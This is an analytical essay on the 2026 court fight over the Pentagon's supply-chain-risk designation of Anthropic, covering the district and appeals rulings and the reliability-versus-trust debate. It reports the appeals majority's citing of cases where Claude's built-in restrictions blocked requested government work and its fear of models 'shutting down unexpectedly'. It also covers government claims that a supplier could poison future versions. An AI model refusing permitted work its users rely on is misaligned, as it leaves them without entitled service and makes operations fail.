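Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this covers covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, she had asked at a hearing in March why anyone should suspect a company of building in a kill switch because it asks questions.

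The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. The California court observed that any software supplier could do that, so only the government's lack of "trust" set Anthropic apart. Lin found that this distrust came from the company's public criticism and that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

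Lin gave particular weight to two facts: the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur. Lin did not order the military to use Claude, and everyone agreed that the military could choose another supplier. But she struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute.

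On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which Congress passed in 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read this law as covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the person's motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law.

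Katsas did not think the lack of a back door settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training and the military cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". The majority also noted occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The best-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. But the majority had a graver worry, which Katsas described as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

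The two courts disagreed outright on free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI. There is evidence for both conclusions. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, and a company that signed would presumably have escaped the designation that week. But the government could have ended the contract quietly, and it complained repeatedly about the press in its own memorandum.

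Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it should have a similar meaning and require deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that ordinary licence terms could now make a company a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind.

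Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands for now. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its contracts and bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but contractors may use Claude in other work, and other government agencies may use it too.

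### A machine's reliability and a supplier's trustworthiness

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly about whether a machine is reliable, while the Pentagon's was mostly about whether a company can be trusted. Both could be right. Claude may be too unreliable to choose targets, and an army may still be unwise to depend on a supplier that reserves the right to object to that use.

Amodei's claim has the right form, since he names a task and says that current systems are not good enough at it. But in his statement he gives no failure rate and no standard that a better system would have to meet. The Pentagon did not try to show that Claude was good enough. It could have answered that its own directive already requires testing, so a supplier's restriction adds nothing. That is a good answer as long as the tests are good and the rewritten directive still requires them.

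The Pentagon was right to see that some of its disagreement with Anthropic was about authority. If reliability had been Anthropic's only concern, the Pentagon could have treated the restriction like the posted weight limit on Simpson and Müller's bridge and asked what evidence would justify relaxing it. But the restriction on surveillance rested mainly on the company's view of what a democracy should do, so no improvement in Claude's accuracy would have removed it.

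The claim about the company is harder to support if it means that Anthropic was untrustworthy. On Hawley's account, distrust makes sense only where there is a commitment, and Anthropic had never promised to allow autonomous warfare, which its contracts had always excluded. Declining to make a new promise was therefore not a "betrayal", as Hegseth called it. The comment about the contractor's operation supports him better, since it might suggest that the company would reopen terms it had already agreed to, but a single remark with no action after it is weak evidence.

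The claim is much stronger if it is only about reliance. A military planner needs to know whether the next version of Claude will do the work, and it doesn't matter to him whether it refuses on principle or malfunctions. Katsas's reading of the 2018 law is in effect a test of reliance, since it ignores motives. Lin and Henderson read their statutes as tests of something closer to trustworthiness, because sabotage and deception require bad intent. The trouble with the majority's reading is that the label still sounds like an accusation of treachery, which is how Hegseth used it.

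Anthropic's refusal was also unlike the refusals at My Lai and in Moscow. Thompson confronted soldiers who were committing murder, whereas the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, two of which the company refused. Citizens who fear that software will remove the soldier's power to refuse may be glad that somebody still has it. But they did not elect Amodei, and Davidson and his co-authors count the leaders of AI companies among the people who might misuse such power. A legislature could set the same limits in law, where they would bind every supplier and voters could change them. Congress had not done so when Hegseth made his demand.

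### The captain who sets terms

Hired captains also negotiated. An Italian captain might refuse to campaign in winter, and a city that depended on him had to take his terms seriously. Machiavelli would recognise Hegseth's complaint that an able agent had become too important to control. Some of the remedies are also old, such as hiring a second captain before he is needed.

The comparison fails first over who controls the force. A captain rode with his men and could turn them against his employer at once, as Wagner's leader did in 2023. Anthropic could not recall or redirect a version of Claude that the military had already installed. In that respect it was more like an armourer, who can refuse further sales but cannot control the weapons he has already sold. Anthropic does control future versions, but the military tests each one before using it and has months to find another supplier.

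People distrust mercenaries because they might do anything for money. The Pentagon had the opposite complaint about Anthropic, which declined to do two things even though refusing put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. The refusal doesn't prove good character, because a reputation for caution may be worth more to an AI company than one contract.

A captain's terms were also useful to the city. If he said in the spring that he would not fight in winter, the city still had time to make other plans. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar argument in the company's petition. Such a supplier has a strong reason to sign and keep quiet about its doubts about its own product, and the soldiers using it and the villagers on the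 road are the people likely to find out about them.
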